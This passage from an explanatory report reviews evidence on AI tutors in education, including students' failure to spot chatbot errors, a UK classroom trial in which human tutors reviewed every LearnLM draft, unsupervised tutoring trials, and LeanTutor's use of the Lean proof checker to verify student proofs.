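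Marking a correct answer as wrong did clear harm only in the survey, and that estimate is based on only 19 answers. In the interviews, students had to explain their thinking, which may have protected them. Most of those who then gave a wrong answer still understood the code but had made their wording too vague.

The evidence that errors harm learning is mixed. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, learners who received only erroneous feedback on mathematics still improved more than learners who received none. They also spent more time and felt more confused, so the errors may have led them to work things out for themselves. They rated the feedback as more useful than did learners who received only correct feedback or an even mix of correct and erroneous feedback. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the errors. The result is a reason not to assume that every error damages learning,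 but it does not support leaving errors in.

Noticing an error doesn't always make students more cautious, either. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students rated a tutor lower after a mistake but usually explained the mistake away, whether they believed the tutor was a person or an AI. One student's tutor accepted an answer that said the opposite of the correct one. The student noticed only after seeing the sample answers, and called the mistake "expected".

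Changing how the chatbot writes can help a little. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* found that learners detected more logical errors when the answers were shorter, although they didn't consult other sources more often. They adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. When every answer carries a warning, students can't use the warning to decide which answers to check.

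Li suggests that students should not use chatbots when they first learn a concept, but only later, when they are preparing for a test. That would reduce the harm from undetected errors, but it would deny immediate help to beginners, who may have no one else to ask.

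## Tutoring systems whose messages are checked

Students seldom notice faulty feedback, so some developers add a check before it reaches them. A human tutor can read each message a model drafts, or a program can check the student's reasoning so that the model can base its hint on a reliable verdict. Researchers have tried the human check in classrooms, but they have tested the software check only on proofs they wrote themselves.

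### A tutor reads every draft

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a seven-week trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a company with an online maths platform, ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial involved 165 students (aged 13 to 15) and 17 qualified teachers who worked as online tutors. The model, LearnLM, was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

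Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received one of three kinds of help:

- a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that wrong answer (all 91 students in the comparison group)
- an online chat with a tutor working alone
- an online chat with LearnLM, in which a tutor approved, edited or replaced every draft before the student saw it

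The other 74 students had chats, and each time the platform chose between the two kinds at random. LearnLM had an easier task than the models that had to find the first wrong line in a worked solution, because Eedi supplied the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with only one or two characters changed, usually an emoji. They edited or replaced 926 in all, mostly for three reasons.

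| Reason | Share of edits | LearnLM's draft | Tutor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | Asks a student with the right answer to explain it | Gives the explanation |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | Asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means here | Asks how many students are in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | "Okay" | "Great" |

After the trial, the tutors reviewed the changed drafts and found five factual errors but no harmful content. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. Another said the student had picked "Certain" when the answer was "Impossible", a state-tracking error. The tutors had edited all five before sending them.

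Five errors in 3,617 drafts is a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate may be higher. The review covered only drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged, whether through automation bias or haste. The trial therefore can't show what share of errors the tutors caught. Planting a few errors in the drafts, as in the trials with physicians, would have measured this.

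### Results for students

The table shows the estimated share of correct answers after each kind of help, adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Measure | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

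Students did clearly better on the first two measures with either kind of chat than with written hints, and the two kinds of chat differed little. The third measure is the best evidence of lasting learning, because students answered without help. On that measure, students who had LearnLM with a tutor did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had a tutor alone, but the 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference) runs from −1.4 to 12.4. An advantage is therefore likely, but there may be no difference.

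The real uncertainty is probably larger because the comparison uses 704 chats from at most 74 students, and the analysis does not appear to allow for the similarity between chats with the same student. The same tutors handled both kinds of chat, and three of the five the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's questions. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would understate the model's benefit.

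### What the trial cannot show about an unsupervised tutor

No student in the trial received unsupervised messages from LearnLM, so the trial tested a model and a teacher working together. Stanford's SCALE education initiative therefore interprets the trial too generously in its *Research Notes*, which describe it as a sign that AI can teach reliably without human help.

A typical chat had about eight drafts. If the tutors' edits had fallen at random, only about 12% of chats (0.764^8) would have needed no more than trivial changes. The true share is probably higher, because edits cluster in difficult conversations. Many edits were also minor improvements that a student could have done without. Edits to pacing may have mattered more, since tutors reported that LearnLM kept questioning students who had already understood, and that some became frustrated and lost interest. Students might have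 learned just as much without supervision, or considerably less.

Eedi's second trial with Google DeepMind won't settle this either, because a human still reviews every message in both groups with an AI tutor, as Eedi's *Launched* explains. The trial began in April 2026 with 1,525 students in ten schools, and it fixes other weaknesses of the first. According to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student has the same kind of help throughout, and the main outcome is an independent maths test. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them. A US trial of Eedi's tutor, *Bridging the Gap*, runs until June 2027, and Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* says the company's model keeps human supervision.

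### Trials without a check on each message

Other trials in 2026 let AI tutors communicate with learners directly. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,383 adults preparing for questions from the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate courses. Each participant spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Scores rose by 6.2 percentage points more with the AI tutors than with the videos. The AI tutors came within 0.6 points of the human tutors, close enough to be equivalent under the study's criteria. The results also met those criteria for the maths section alone, but not for the verbal section.

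Any errors in the AI tutors' messages did not cancel the benefit of an hour's tutoring, but Northcutt and colleagues did not count them. Students disputed about 11% of the answers to maths practice problems from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor, and nobody checked how often the students were right. Participants took the final test straight after the session, so the study can't show whether wrong explanations did harm later. It also had no group that practised alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tutoring.

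Results were more modest in a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In the UK trial, by contrast, a wrong answer automatically started a chat with a waiting tutor.

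Results at universities are mixed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that tools designed by the students' own instructors improved results in supervised exams. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes an AI assistant that reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports on a Stanford brief that identifies the human tutor's level of involvement as a key factor. The evidence is still sparse but growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies in November, up from 20 in March.

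A trial could measure what supervision adds only by randomly assigning students to the same AI tutor with or without supervision. Neither UK trial does this, nor did *StudentBench* or the Tennessee trial.

### Translating a proof for a program to check

LeanTutor replaces the human check with Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. Mathematicians already use Lean, but its syntax is hard for students to learn. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, therefore let the student write in ordinary English and had a language model translate:

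1. The model turns each line of the student's proof into one Lean command, with the instructor's solution as a guide. Lean checks each command before the model translates the next line.
2. If Lean rejects a command, the system removes it and looks for a better one. The model proposes 12 commands, Lean tests them, and the search continues until it completes the proof or reaches its limit of eight steps.
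3. The model receives Lean's error message and the next correct command. It writes an explanation of the mistake, a guiding question and an explicit next step.

One of the test proofs concerns the rule a + b = b + a for whole numbers from 0 upward. It uses induction, which means proving the rule for b = 0 and then showing that if it holds for some number d, it also holds for d + 1. The table gives the student's lines, shortened, with their correct translations.

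| Student's line | Lean command | Lean's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction on b | `induction b with d hd` | Accepted |
| a + 0 is a | `rw [add_zero]` | Accepted |
| 0 + a is a | `rw [zero_add]` | Accepted |
| Both sides are equal, so the rule holds for b = 0 | `rfl` | Accepted |
| (d + 1) + a is (d + a) + 1 | `rw [succ_add]` | Accepted |
| a + (d + 1) is (a + d) + 1 | `rw [add_succ]` | Accepted |
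| Both sides are equal, so the proof is complete | `rfl` | Rejected |

Lean rejects the last line because one side is (a + d) + 1 and the other is (d + a) + 1. The student has left out the step that uses the assumption a + d = d + a. The search should find the missing command, `rw [hd]`, and a good guiding question would then be "What have you assumed about a + d?"

### How accurate each stage was

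Patel and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for all three stages. They tested it on proofs about whole numbers and created the faulty proofs by deleting a step from correct ones.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Single steps of correct proofs | 56.8% of 900 |
| Translation | Correct proofs with every step right | 18.0% of 150 |
| Translation and check | Faulty proofs translated correctly up to the mistake, which Lean then rejected | 30.1% of 146 |
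| Search for the next step | No separate result | – |
| Feedback | Accuracy of the explanation of the mistake | 3.4 out of 5 |
| Feedback | Accuracy of the guiding question | 3.7 out of 5 |
| Feedback | Accuracy of the explicit next step | 3.7 out of 5 |

The feedback scores come from only 21 faulty proofs, all of which the model had translated successfully, and a single graduate student rated the feedback on each proof. The same model without Lean scored 3.4, 3.1 and 2.8, so Lean improved the questions and next steps but not the explanations of what had gone wrong. GPT-4 also rated the feedback and preferred the version without Lean on almost every measure, but Patel and colleagues disregarded its ratings because they differed from the human ones.

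Lean does not check the model's feedback to the student. In one test, the student had to prove that every whole number except 0 comes directly after another whole number, and left out the case of 0. The translation succeeded, but the model's feedback was that the student had used induction on the wrong thing. The rater gave this explanation 1 out of 5 for accuracy.

### When the translation is wrong

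Lean can guarantee only that the translated proof follows the rules, and the translation may not match what the student wrote. A faulty translation can therefore lead a tutor to accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. Robot plan verifiers have the same weakness when a language model writes the description of the task.

The system can reject correct work because it treats almost any error message from Lean as the student's mistake, even if the model has written an invalid command for a correct line. In 82% of the correct proofs, at least one command did not match the student's line. Some of these commands would still have passed, so the share of students wrongly corrected would be lower than 82%. Patel and colleagues say spot checks did not show false alarms to be a major problem, but they give no rate.

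The second error is to pass unsound work. In the proof of a + b = b + a, the model might translate the student's last line as `rw [hd]`, copying the missing step from the instructor's solution. Lean would accept the command, so the system would not point out the gap. In 51% of the wrong translations, the model had used a command from the instructor's solution instead of the one that matched the student's line.

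The instructor's solution still helped overall, raising accuracy on single steps from 32.9% to 56.8%. But when the correct command did not appear in the solution, the model translated only 32% of the steps correctly, so a student with an original method would get the least reliable check. A current model would probably translate far better than gpt-4o-mini but would still need testing on students' own writing, because the researchers wrote all the proofs in this test.

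### Why proofs suit the method

Whether a proof is valid depends only on what is on the page and on rules that mathematicians can write down completely. In a course, the search is also small because the instructor knows a solution and which earlier results students may use. Even so, LeanTutor assumes that each line of English corresponds to one Lean command, but in more advanced mathematics a phrase such as "by symmetry" may need many.

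There is no comparable set of rules for judging whether an essay interprets a poem well or weighs historical evidence fairly. A program could check the units and arithmetic in a laboratory report, but not whether the student read the thermometer correctly or rinsed the flask. A human tutor can judge an essay, and can watch an experiment if they are in the room. The UK trial is weak evidence even for human-checked AI tutoring in those subjects, because LearnLM had precise maths questions and ready-made explanations of the wrong answers.

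### Cost, speed and coverage

After the UK trial, six tutors took part in an informal simulation while six others played students. A supervised chat took longer than one with a tutor alone, but tutors could handle more chats at once.

| | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
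| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The saving is only 14%, because the tutor's time makes up more than 99% of the cost of a supervised chat, while the model costs about a third of a penny. Schools and companies therefore have a strong financial reason to reduce supervision once they trust the model. In *StudentBench*, the cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 US cents per session, compared with a reference price of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

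The software check is also cheap to run. The LeanTutor experiments cost less than $4 in total, although Patel and colleagues do not report how long a student would wait for a hint. Preparation takes the most effort, because an instructor needs a Lean version of a solution to every problem. That effort could be worthwhile for a large course that sets the same proofs every year, but not for a teacher who writes new questions each week.

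Lean checks only the student's reasoning, whereas the tutors in the UK trial checked the messages sent to students. Nearly two-thirds of the tutors' edits concerned pacing or tone, which a proof checker can't judge. But a tutor reading dozens of drafts an hour could easily miss a gap in a proof that Lean would catch every time, if the proof was translated correctly.
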